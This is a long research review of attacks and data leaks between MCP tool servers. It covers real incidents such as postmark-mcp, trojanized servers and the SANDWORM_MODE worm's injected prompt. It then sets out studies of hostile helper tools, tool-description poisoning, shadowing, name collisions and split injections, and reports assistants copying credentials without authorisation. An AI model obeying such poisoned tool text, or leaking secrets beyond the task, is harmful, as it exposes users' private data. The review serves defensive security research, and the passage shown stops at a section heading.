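Asana, a maker of project management software, released a tool server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let users of the server see data from other organisations' accounts. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice to customers, in which Asana said that no hack or malicious activity had caused the exposure. There was no indication that anyone had viewed the data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* explains that each user's own access scope still limited what the bug could expose. According to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), Asana kept the server off until 17 June and reset all connections.

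The failure in the Asana case was between customers of a single server, although the case is sometimes grouped with attacks on MCP. Connecting other tool servers did not change a user's exposure.

The postmark-mcp case in September 2025 involved a hostile server. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. A developer copied the code of Postmark's own tool server and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. The package worked normally for 15 versions, but version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

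Koi, the security company that found the line of code, called this the first sighting of a malicious MCP server in the real world. The model wrote an ordinary call with the right recipient and text, and the server's code then added the extra address. The attack needed no prompt injection, and an approval dialog would have shown nothing unusual. Koi also suggested that an assistant will copy mail to a stranger if a tool tells it to, which is a poor description of this attack.

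Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations were affected, but called this guesswork. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, barely more than one week at Koi's rate, so there may have been considerably fewer victims. Removing the package from npm did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

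The fault in postmark-mcp lay within one server, and the hostile package did not cause other servers to release data. If a user had asked to include a file from another server in an email, the attacker would have received the file too, but only because the user had chosen to pass it to the mail server.

### Incidents in 2026

Criminals began to use tool servers to spread malware. In February 2026 the security company Straiker described a malicious copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker (The Hacker News, *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer*, 2026). The attackers created at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look established and submitted the copy to MCP Market, a directory of servers. People who downloaded and ran it got StealC, a program that steals passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

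A similar campaign was still active in late November. Two fake servers on GitHub offered to check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. As soon as the host started one of them, the server downloaded a password stealer and a program that tampers with the clipboard, according to research by the security company Apiiro, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) notes that the malware targeted Windows users and ran before the first tool call. Apiiro found that the attackers' 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but this total doesn't show how much came from the two fake servers.

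Neither campaign had to manipulate the model, because a local server already runs with the user's permissions. The malware could take stored credentials, including any that gave access to data on the user's other servers. Damage could spread between servers this way, but it would do so through the operating system, as it could with any other malicious program. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX Security calls the mechanism that starts local servers a systemic vulnerability, while Anthropic calls it expected behaviour.

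SANDWORM_MODE, a worm discovered in February 2026, came closest to the laboratory attacks. It spread through at least 19 npm packages, many with names resembling those of popular tools. The security company Socket's report, *SANDWORM_MODE*, describes a component that adds a hostile MCP server containing a prompt injection to the victim's coding assistant. SecurityWeek lists the targeted assistants as Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. According to SC Media, the injected text was meant to make the assistant hand over credentials without telling the user. Endor Labs analysed the packages independently and found the same component. By then npm no longer offered any of the known packages.

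Criminals have released a worm that tries to steer a model through a tool server. Its code shows what they intended, but not that any victim's assistant obeyed or that the stolen data came through another tool server. The worm also stole credentials directly, without a model, so it is hard to attribute a particular theft to the prompt injection.

The German web host Mittwald suffered a more conventional break-in through its MCP server, which let customers manage their websites with an AI assistant. According to the company's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*), an attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then posed as a normal customer and exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and shut the server down. The attacker had been reading session tokens, which are temporary proofs that a user has logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. Another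 attack followed in the night before 12 November.

In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the flaw that exposed Mittwald was in the company's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. Mittwald thought the attacker had used AI because some steps followed each other within seconds, but ordinary scripts can be that fast. The attack harmed customers through a flaw in one company's server, and there is no sign that text from an unrelated server played any part.

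Researchers also found two flaws in 2026 that could have let one server harm another without manipulating a model. One was in a WhatsApp server, whose local component accepted commands from any program running under the user's account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555* lists other MCP servers among the programs that could have sent WhatsApp messages as the user, or read the user's files and sent them out as attachments. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 20 July and rates its severity as high, at 7.7 out of 10. Unlike in Invariant Labs' demonstration, one server's code could operate the other directly, so a sandbox that blocked the connection would have helped.

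The other flaw, in the official Python library for MCP, let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The reports of these two vulnerabilities are not evidence that anyone exploited them against real users.

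### What single cases can establish

One successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible on the software tested. The WhatsApp and Trivial Trojans demonstrations prove this for attacks from one MCP server to another, and Rehberger's proves it for attacks between the predecessors of MCP servers. These demonstrations are enough to refute the claim that separate connections isolate servers from one another.

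But a demonstration doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. Researchers can adjust the attack text until it works, as Invariant Labs did with its WhatsApp message, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Several of the companies involved sell protection against the attacks they describe. Most of the demonstrations date from 2025, and the models and hosts have changed since then.

As of early December 2026, no confirmed attack on real users appears to have crossed from one tool server to another through the model. SANDWORM_MODE could have attempted this kind of attack, but the only public evidence is its code. The harm that companies have confirmed, at Mittwald and among users of postmark-mcp, came through a single server in each case.

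There may be no confirmed case because attackers have not needed the model, since malware in a local server is an easier route. If so, cross-server attacks would become more attractive as people moved to remote servers, which cannot run code on the user's machine. Such attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Koi could find postmark-mcp's extra line by examining the package, but a remote server can show a hostile description to a few users for an hour and then restore the original. The only trace may be a message that the user approved. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence that these attacks are not yet common, but only weak evidence that they don't occur.

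## Controlled tests with one hostile server among trusted ones

In a controlled test, researchers repeat an attack under fixed conditions and usually report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker reached the goal. For attacks by one tool on another, published rates range from almost zero to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers had the hostile tool attempt and what they counted as success, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test's set-up.

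### Adding trusted servers beside a hostile one

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios against assistants connected to MCP servers. They adapted 312 scenarios from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two established benchmarks for prompt injection, and wrote the other 137 to cover sampling and attacks across servers. Four of the five servers were ordinary ones for files, Git repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was their own adversarial server. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

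In one series of tests, the attacker controlled a single server while the number of servers around it varied.

| Servers connected, one of them hostile | Attack success rate | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The cascade rate is how often the attack also compromised another server's operation. Maloyan and Namiot don't say whether it is a share of all runs or only of the successful ones. With five servers, the attack therefore compromised another server in 72% of all runs under the first interpretation, or about 57% under the second.

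In the first row, the hostile server had no other server to attack, and it still succeeded in almost half the runs. The added servers account for about 30 percentage points of the 78.3%.

Each additional honest server turned about a fifth of the remaining failed attacks into successes, as if it gave the attacker one more independent chance of one in five. The share of attacks that failed fell from 52.2% with one server to 41.6% with two, 32.9% with three and 21.7% with five. If the pattern continued, about 93% of attacks would succeed against a user with ten servers. That is an extrapolation from four data points, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that set-ups with dozens of servers may behave differently. They also don't break the results down by which server joined, although the combination may matter more than the count.

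### Whether the protocol itself adds the risk

Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attacks without MCP, with the application calling the same tools as ordinary functions. Attacks across servers succeeded in 61.3% of runs with MCP and in 19.7% without it. For all attack types together, the rates were 52.8% and 26.4%. The paper's summary gives the increase as 23 to 41%, although the differences in its results range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

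They attribute the largest gap to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. This cannot explain the gap, because the set-up they compared MCP with also lacks those boundaries, and its model reads every tool's description and results in one context window. They also kept the injected text, the prompting and the function of each tool the same. The cause may lie in how the MCP versions of the tools presented their text to the model, which the experiment did not isolate.

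The 19.7% figure confirms that text from one tool can misdirect the use of another without MCP, as the ChatGPT plugin attacks suggested in 2023. If a developer replaced MCP with direct function calls, the tools would still share a context.

Maloyan and Namiot say they examined "v1.0" of the specification, from December 2024, but the protocol's revisions are identified by date instead of version number, so it is unclear which text they mean.

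In the paper's test of sampling requests from servers, attacks succeeded at rates from 58.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% with Llama. The paper also reports that Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue gave users no sign that a prompt had come from a server. It does not show that any of those three hosts accepted sampling requests, and a host that rejects them has no such prompts to mark. Because the success rates are by model, not by host, it is unclear whether the attack would have worked in those products. This matters less for new software, since the maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026.

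### The price of keeping servers apart

The study's most useful measurements compare three levels of isolation. At the first level, data moves freely between servers. At the second, the host asks the user before passing data from one server to another. At the third, the host blocks all data transfer between servers.

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
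| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Approval prompts seem worthwhile here, since they reduce attack success by about 30 points and task completion by only about 7. Replacing prompts with a complete block reduces attack success by another 23 points, but it also reduces task completion by almost 26 more. The packing-list request would fail under a complete block. How much a real user would lose depends on how many of her requests combine servers, and someone who mostly uses one server at a time would lose much less than the table shows.

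Maloyan and Namiot did not test the prompts on people, and they assumed in their figures that users review every prompt carefully. They acknowledge that users may get into the habit of clicking "Allow". The WhatsApp demonstration also showed that a dialog can hide the stolen data from a user who does look. The 31.7% therefore better reflects what approval prompts might achieve with attentive users than what they would achieve in practice.

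The 8.7% is also odd, because no attack across servers should succeed if no data or instruction can pass between them. Either the block let something through, or the scoring counted something other than an effect on another server. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the attacks that still succeed against their defences mainly to hostile text in content that the user legitimately retrieved, which would account for attacks within one server but not for attacks across servers.

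They also tried a simpler measure, adding a line to the system prompt that told the model never to pass data between tool servers without the user's explicit confirmation. Attacks across servers still succeeded in 47.2% of runs, down from 61.3%.

Maloyan and Namiot compare the warning's 47.2% attack rate with 8.7% for AttestMCP, their proposed extension of the protocol with signed certificates for servers. But 8.7% is the rate for a complete block, and AttestMCP's stated default is to ask the user, which gave 31.7%. The warning's rate is 15.5 points higher than the default's and 38.5 points higher than the complete block's. The 8.7% attack rate and the 87.4% task completion come from different settings, so a user can't get both at once. Maloyan and Namiot don't report task completion for the warning, so its effect on completion is unknown.

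### Tools that pose as helpers

In most of the attacks described so far, the hostile text contains instructions unrelated to the user's task. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a less conspicuous method, in which the hostile tool is presented as an aid to another supplier's tool and the model calls it because that aid is relevant. The study used LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building language model applications, each with a large catalogue of ready-made tools.

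A hostile tool can get itself called before the tool it targets. LangChain's YouTube search tool takes the search words and the number of results, separated by a comma. Li and colleagues wrote a tool that was presented as a way to prepare input in this format.

1. The user asks for videos on some topic.
2. The model sees that the search tool needs a comma-separated list and that another tool offers to make one. It calls the helper first, with the user's search words.
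3. The helper's server returns a correctly formatted list. If the search concerns a certain political candidate, it substitutes words about a scandal.
4. The model passes the list to the real YouTube tool, which runs the search it received.

In the other position, the hostile tool runs after the victim. A second hostile tool was presented as a format checker for financial data, so the model called it after a genuine stock-price tool had returned its results. The hostile tool raised the price by 10% and returned the altered data for the model to report.

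Li and colleagues call this kind of alteration polluting, and they call theft by the same route harvesting. The hostile tool cannot read the other tools' results directly, so it defines arguments that the model fills with those results. They placed a hostile tool beside one that finds the nearest airport. The hostile tool supposedly checked the location the user had typed against her current address, and the model supplied the address whenever it was in the context.

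A model may call a hostile helper tool even when it doesn't need the help. Yahoo's financial news tool takes a company's stock symbol, such as AAPL for Apple, and GPT-4o-mini knew the symbols well enough to use the tool unaided. The model still called a hostile tool for converting names to symbols when one was available. Li and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to prefer outside information to what they already know.

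The weather company could try the same thing with a tool that offers to check recipients' addresses before the assistant sends mail. The company would learn whom the user writes to, and the tool could return a different address. A reviewer could not easily call anything in the tool's description an attack. Emphatic wording would not reveal the attack either, since the descriptions of some popular legitimate tools also tell the model to use them always or whenever some condition holds.

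### How often the helpers succeeded

To measure this on a larger scale, Li and colleagues built Chord, a program that automatically attacks a given tool. Chord uses GPT-4o to write a hostile helper tailored to the victim tool, then starts a fresh assistant and gives it a task that needs the victim. It runs five such tasks with the helper placed before the victim and five with it placed after. If the assistant calls the helper in fewer than three of the five, Chord rewrites the helper's description and tries again. Once a helper has hijacked a task, Chord runs further rounds to test whether it can harvest or pollute data.

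The researchers collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025 and tested the 66 they could run without a paid account or complex external setup.

| | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Data harvested | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Data polluted | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper rounds the first two percentages down to 75% and 72%. Its introduction also describes the harvesting and polluting rates as shares of the hijacked tools, but they are shares of all 66 tools. Chord harvested data from 48 of the 50 hijacked tools, or 96%, so once the model had accepted a helper, it nearly always disclosed the data in at least one round.

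The table includes a tool if the attack worked at least once in five rounds, in either position. This threshold is low, since an attack that worked only one time in five would meet it for about 89% of tools (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). The rates per round are a better guide to reliability. Among the hijacked LangChain tools, the median hijacking rate was 100% with the helper before the victim and 60% with it after. For LlamaIndex, the medians were 100% and 80%. The median harvesting rate in LangChain was 100% with the helper before the victim and 30% with it after. Polluting was less reliable, and half of the tools that Chord polluted at least once were polluted in two or more rounds of five.

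In one test, the polluted value changed a request for Netflix's share price into one for Nike's. An assistant authorized to trade could have bought the wrong company's shares, even though every tool except the helper worked as designed.

These results describe what happens after someone installs a hostile tool, not how common such tools are. The 66 victim tools have no bug to fix. Li and colleagues argue that MCP servers are exposed to the same attack because the model chooses among their tools by reading the same kind of description. The reasoning is sound, but all 66 tests took place in the two frameworks, so they don't confirm it for MCP servers.

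Filters designed for ordinary prompt injection made little difference. Li and colleagues repeated the attacks on ten of the hijacked tools with four existing defences, one at a time. With the helper before the victim, the hijacking rate was 77.8% without a defence and between 60.5% and 76.9% with one. Harvesting succeeded in 49.4% of attempts without a defence and in 50.0% to 59.0% with one. A filter that looks for out-of-place instructions finds none in a tool that seems to belong to the task. IsolateGPT and ACE, which run tools in separate compartments, also let a hostile helper through in smaller trials.

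More capable models were easier to hijack. When Li and colleagues ran the LangChain helpers on three models, GPT-4o called the helper before the victim in 75.2% of runs, GPT-OSS 120B in 57.9% and Llama 4 Scout in 25.9%. Llama often failed to recognise that one tool was supposed to run before the other, or wrote calls that did not work, so its lower rate was due more to poor tool use than to resistance to the attack. The comparison probably overstates GPT-4o's relative vulnerability, because Chord had developed the helpers with that model. Even so, the attack depends on the model understanding how tools fit together, so it may not become less effective as models get better at using tools.

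### Choosing between rival tools

A hostile tool can also replace a trusted one that does the same job. Li and colleagues offered the model Qwen 2.5 a standard Google search tool and a hostile search tool described as optimised for quick answers, and it chose the hostile tool for all 30 queries. They then automated the rewriting of descriptions to make a model more likely to choose a tool. GPT-4o-mini chose the tool with the rewritten description over Google's every time, but never over You Search or Jina Search, whose descriptions already had some of the features that make models choose a tool. Persuasive wording evidently affects which tool a model chooses, and honest suppliers can use it too.

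*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this attack on MCP tools, with ten runs for each of four trusted tools. The assistant used the hostile tool in 80 to 100% of runs when that tool claimed that the original was out of date, and in 50 to 90% when it only claimed to be the best option.

A model that picked at random between two equivalent tools would choose the hostile one half the time, so the lowest of these results, five runs in ten, may show no influence. Li and colleagues found that many of Llama 3.1's results near 50% arose because it tended to call whichever tool was listed first. Guo and colleagues report no runs with a harmless duplicate, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the description. The claim that the original tool was out of date gives more reliable evidence of influence, because the hostile tool was chosen in 35 of 40 runs.

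Name collisions gave the most one-sided results. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran each attack 15 times on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and Cursor on its automatic setting. Giving a hostile tool almost the same name as a trusted tool succeeded in all 15 runs on every host, as did giving a hostile server the same name as a trusted server.

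Yang and colleagues also write that Cursor appeared to choose at random between similarly named tools, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Random choices between two tools would favour the hostile one 15 times in a row about once in 33,000 attempts. The default order of priority they mention is the likelier explanation. If so, the outcome could depend on the order in which the host lists the tools, which the host can control. The tests predate the protocol's July 2026 recommendation that hosts be able to tell such tools apart.

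### Shadowing and attacks in several pieces

Results for shadowing vary much more between studies. Guo and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded in eight of ten runs against a weather tool and seven of ten against a tool that fetches web pages. Yang and colleagues had the model call a trusted verification tool and then a second tool, whose description caused the model to alter the verified result. This worked in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4.1, 20% on Claude Desktop and 6.7% on Cursor.

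Yang and colleagues traced Cursor's figure to a limit on repeated or sequential tool calls within one turn. The limit stopped the attack before its second step, so the figure is not a sign of better judgment. It would presumably also interfere with legitimate tasks that need several tools.

The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, eight successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate of about 49% to 94%, Claude Desktop's three in 15 with 7% to 45%, and GPT-4.1's eight in 15 with 30% to 75%. The ranges for those two hosts overlap, so the test does not establish that one resists shadowing better than the other. Guo and colleagues don't name the model they used, so it is unclear whether their higher rates come from the model, the host or the wording of the attack.

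Yang and colleagues repeated the shadowing test with two add-on defences, FAN and MCIP. FAN reduced the successes to one of 15 attempts on Claude Desktop, two with GPT-4.1 and none on Cursor. With MCIP, the number of successes stayed the same on two of the hosts and rose from eight to 13 with GPT-4.1, though chance could explain that difference in samples this small. Neither defence stopped any of the attacks that used the near-identical tool name on Claude Desktop or Cursor.

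An attacker can divide hostile text among several tools so that each looks harmless. Guo and colleagues tried this with two calculator tools. From the first tool's description, the model learned to put sensitive data in an argument called "sidenote". The second tool had an argument of the same name but didn't explain its purpose. In three of ten runs, the model filled in the second tool's argument using what it had learned from the first.

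ShareLock, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, works mainly by distributing one attack across multiple tool descriptions (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026, *Labels Are Not Endpoints*). The model reads all the descriptions together and can combine the parts, but a reviewer or scanner that examines them one at a time never sees the whole. The attacker doesn't need to control several servers, since one server can offer many tools. Checking all of a server's tools together would catch more, unless the attacker published the parts through suppliers that appeared unrelated.

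Ahmed and Abbas also include several larger benchmarks in this field. MCPTox tests poisoned tool descriptions on real MCP servers. MCP-ITP is closer to shadowing, because its hostile text steers a trusted, high-privilege tool even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. MCP Security Bench (MSB) and MCP-SafetyBench cover attacks at several stages of tool use, including tasks that involve more than one server. An overall success rate from either benchmark would combine attacks on other servers with attacks confined to the hostile one, so it would not measure isolation.

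Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is the newest model named in these experiments, and none of the rates comes from a model released in the second half of 2026. Training can teach a model to refuse suspicious instructions, and Claude Desktop refused most of the shadowing attempts. But it chose the impostor in every name-collision test, where the attack needs no suspicious instruction. The hostile helpers also worked best on the most capable of the three models that ran them. Better models may therefore make crude attacks rarer without making it safe for one server to influence another.

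### When the scoring depends on the label

Ahmed and Abbas raise a more basic objection, which they discovered by auditing their own work. They had run 10,200 tests on four small open models with mock tools, including one that read an internal note and one that wrote to an outbox. The tool descriptions were clean in some tests, and in others they contained an instruction to forward whatever the model retrieved. At first, attacks seemed to succeed only with the poisoned descriptions.

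The scoring program partly guaranteed that result. It could record an attack as successful only if a flag for the presence of hostile text was on, and the flag was always off in the clean tests. With the flag on, using two tools was enough to count as a successful attack. An assistant that did exactly what the user asked, with two tools, therefore counted as safe in a clean test and compromised in a poisoned one.

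Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this error. Let B be the record of what the assistant did, T the label for the version of the text it received, and f(B, T) the score. For any fixed B, changing only the label should not change the score, so f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁). Their original scoring failed this test. A score that passes could still measure the wrong thing if its definition of an unauthorised action is wrong.

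They then scored the records again without the label. The 10,200 tests contained only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 scenarios, because the models ran without randomness and repeated runs gave identical answers. The old scoring had marked 70 of the 180 as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, but in 58 of those the assistant had completed the task as authorised. Another 84 requests, including all 45 sent to Mistral 7B, were unusable because the responses did not follow the test's required format.

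Four cases of the attack remained after the audit. In three, the assistant read the internal note as the user had asked, then wrote the note's full text to the outbox without authorisation. In the fourth, it forwarded a weather report to an outside reviewer. All four involved poisoned text and the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. In the matching clean requests for the three note cases, the assistant took only the authorised actions. The four cases are good evidence that text about one tool can trigger the misuse of another, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

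Ahmed and Abbas rescored only their own tests, so their 58 corrections are not direct evidence about anyone else's results. Their test can still show which other results could have a similar problem.

Guo and colleagues counted a run as a success if the assistant used the malicious tool or produced the result the tool was designed to cause. Using the tool would be ordinary tool selection if the tool were harmless. The hijacking rate in *Les Dissonances* has a similar weakness, because calling a converter before a tool that needs stock symbols is sensible if the converter is harmless. The harvesting and polluting rates are more reliable, since they require data to have reached the hostile tool or a value to have changed.

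Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge each response by comparing it with the attack's intended outcome. Giving the judge that outcome could bias it toward counting doubtful cases as successful attacks, but this would hardly affect a test in which the assistant plainly called the wrong tool 15 times out of 15.

The rise from 58.4% to 78.3% in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment is harder to judge because they do not define a successful attack. If their scoring resembled the program that Ahmed and Abbas had to discard, the rate could rise with the number of servers simply because the assistant had more tools to combine. The paper does not rule out this error, although nothing in it suggests that it occurred.

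Runs with the same servers but no hostile text would help show which leaks the attack caused. Assistants sometimes carry private data from one server to another even when nobody is attacking them, and the benchmark MCPHunt measures these leaks. An experiment without clean runs may wrongly attribute them to the attacker.

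## Data leaks between servers when none is hostile

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested tools with hidden malicious code and found some leaks that the tools had not caused. In one experiment, the assistant followed a fixed script, so no language model chose its steps. With only signature checks in place, data leaked in 114 runs. In six of those runs, the scripted assistant itself forwarded the protected data, and the same leak occurred with a harmless version of the tool.

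A language model can do the same with the mail and file servers. Suppose a user's trip file contains her packing list, her passport number and the card number she used for the hotel, and she asks the assistant to email the packing list to a friend.

1. The model calls read_file. The file server returns the whole file, because the tool has no option to return only the list.
2. The model writes a call to send_mail. It could copy just the packing list into the message, but it pastes in the whole file.
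3. The host sends the call to the mail server, which delivers the message.

The friend and the mail provider now have the passport number. The user had permitted the read and the email, and the task needed both. Checking each call separately would show only an ordinary read and an ordinary email.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a real assistant. A user asked it to email an auditor the date and amount of the latest payment, and it also sent the card number and security code. The paper defines over-exposed data as whatever the assistant read and sent that the user did not mean to send and the receiving tool did not need. In set notation, this is (S \ (I ∪ N)) ∩ T, where T is everything the assistant read, S is what it sent, I is what the user meant to send and N is what the receiving tool needed.

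One study tested 608 chains of tool calls, built from tools listed in the MCP.so directory, with about five requests per chain. At least one request exposed more data than necessary in 57% of the chains, and 38% of all requests did so. Neither figure is a rate of leaks between servers, because a committee of language models judged what was necessary and the tools in a chain are not always on different servers.

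Even an honest server can receive data that the user would not want it to have. The threat model in *ToolMinimize* (2026) includes operators who follow the protocol but keep and analyse the arguments they receive, and others who combine arguments from several calls into a profile of the user.

### Tracking marked credentials

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Les Dissonances*, provides the most detailed measurement of such leaks. In a simulated workplace, the researchers planted fake credentials in three of the 39 files, a database and the assistant's stored memory. Each credential was a distinctive string in a realistic format, such as that of a payment company's access key. A program recorded a leak if the string later appeared in something the assistant wrote or sent to a tool, so no one had to judge what the assistant meant to do.

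The assistant had eight servers, for files, Git repositories, a database, memory, web requests, the time, shell commands and a browser. In 108 of the 147 tasks, a secret could move along one of nine pathways, and the other 39 tasks were controls. Five models did 723 runs each, or 3,615 in total. The main results come from the 387 runs per model in which the workplace contained the main sets of fake credentials.

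One control condition is weaker than it looks because the scoring rules set its leak rate to zero whatever the assistant did. Ahmed and Abbas found this kind of label-dependent scoring in their own work. A better control gave GPT-5.4 the same 108 tasks with different fake credentials. The model leaked in 20.4% of those runs, compared with 25.9% with the original credentials, a difference that chance could explain. The leaks therefore did not depend on one particular set of strings.

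### Required and avoidable copying

Some tasks cannot succeed unless the assistant copies a secret. Li and colleagues consider copying required when the prompt asks for a verbatim copy, the source contains credentials that the assistant can't separate from the rest, and replacing them with placeholders would violate the instruction. One example is a request to "copy everything" to a new project folder. In all other tasks, such as writing a database health report, the assistant could have left the secret out.

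GPT-5.4 copied the secret in 51 of 63 runs where the task required copying it (81.0%) and in 39 of 288 runs where copying was avoidable (13.5%). Across the five models, the rate of avoidable copying ranged from 11.5% to 41.3%. MiniMax M2.7 had the highest rate, even though it completed the most tasks.

A leak counts as "avoidable" if the prompt left room to omit the secret, even if the user would have wanted it included. One prompt in this category asks for a handoff document with everything the user's replacement needs to know, which may well include passwords. Another asks the assistant to update a database to match a team directory, and GPT-5.4 copied access keys from the directory's web page into the database. Some users would consider that a leak, while others would consider it part of the task. Li and colleagues therefore treat the avoidable rate as an upper bound, because they labeled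 prompts without a clear instruction to copy as avoidable by default. They fixed the labels before the runs, and two outsiders who later applied the same rules agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks.

### Pathways and server boundaries

The pathway mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4's overall rates ran from 0.0% to 74.4%, but that spread mixes required with avoidable copying.

| Pathway (GPT-5.4) | All leaks | Avoidable leaks |
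|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file, database or memory | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| Relay through several systems | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Database to file or memory | 28.2% | 15.2% |
| Configuration to script | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Git history to review or audit | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Sensitive data to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| File to documentation | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Secrets met by chance during other work | 0.0% | 0.0% |

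Each pathway had only 39 runs, so the highest observed rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 85%. The second column matters because a task can itself require the copy, as it did in every file-to-file leak.

Li and colleagues suggest that the high leak rate for browsers is likely because a browser returns the whole page and the model has to filter out the secrets, whereas a database query can leave out the password column. They did not test this explanation. The leaks vary in seriousness. When GPT-5.4 wrote a status report from a project dashboard, the marked string it copied in all three runs was an administrator's email address, which many reports would properly include. When it wrote a monitoring report from an admin page, it copied a database password and an access token in all three runs, though no reader of the report needed them.

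Several pathways can stay within one server. For example, the file server alone can copy a folder, or read a configuration file and write a script from it. The range of 11.5% to 41.3% is therefore not a rate of leaks between servers. The paper's nearest measure is a signal called cross_boundary_flow, which combines required and avoidable copying.

| Model | Avoidable leaks | All leaks, of 387 runs | Runs with the cross-boundary signal |
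|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 78 (20.2%) | 41 (10.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 90 (23.3%) | 51 (13.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 141 (36.4%) | 83 (21.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 158 (40.8%) | 71 (18.3%) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 41.3% | 175 (45.2%) | 86 (22.2%) |

By this measure, a secret crossed a boundary in roughly 10% to 20% of all runs, and in about half of the runs that leaked at all. The paper doesn't split the signal into required and avoidable copying, so the rate of avoidable leaks between servers is unknown. If the signal catches every crossing, the last column gives the maximum number of runs with an avoidable leak.

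### Instructions to the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to leak data between servers. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on GPT-5.4, each more specific than the last, and reran the test without instructions for comparison.

| Instruction (GPT-5.4) | Avoidable leaks | All leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 22.9% | 79.4% |
| General privacy reminder | 8.1% | 16.8% | 79.3% |
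| Rules naming what to redact | 1.4% | 4.7% | 79.0% |
| Explanation of the risk, with safe examples | 0.3% | 2.3% | 80.5% |

The 0.3% is a single run out of 288. The other models responded less. In one of the three simulated workplaces, the general reminder left DeepSeek's overall leak rate at 47.2% and lowered MiniMax's only from 50.9% to 48.1%. The most detailed instruction lowered the rates to 12.0% for DeepSeek and 26.9% for MiniMax.

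The 80.5% completion rate probably overstates how well the detailed instruction worked. Subtracting the avoidable leaks from the total shows that the assistant also copied secrets less often when the task required it, down from 48 of 60 runs to 8. By the study's definition, an assistant that redacts the secret in such a task has failed to do what the user asked. Yet the completion rate did not fall, so the program that checked for success must have accepted many redacted copies. A user who wanted a full backup, including credentials, might have found it incomplete.

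### A guard that tracks marked data

An instruction still leaves the decision to the model. Li and colleagues also tried a guard in ordinary code, a simple form of information-flow control that checks write calls for marked values and intervenes when it finds one. They tested it with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the browser pathway, in 39 pairs of runs with and without the guard. It blocked 49 attempted writes. The share of runs with leaks fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, while task completion hardly changed. With so few runs, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 11 to 49 percentage points.

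Half of the guarded runs still leaked. A possible explanation comes from an earlier, less controlled trial, in which some marked values arrived through the web-request server, which the guard did not treat as a source of secrets. A guard of this kind can only stop leaks of data it is set up to track. The experimenters had planted the secrets themselves, but in a real workplace somebody would first have to work out which strings are secret.

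The first version of the paper made a much stronger claim, that a simulated guard cut unsafe writes to zero for four of the five models. Li and colleagues have withdrawn that claim because they found nothing in their data or code that reproduces the result.

### Leaks that string matching misses

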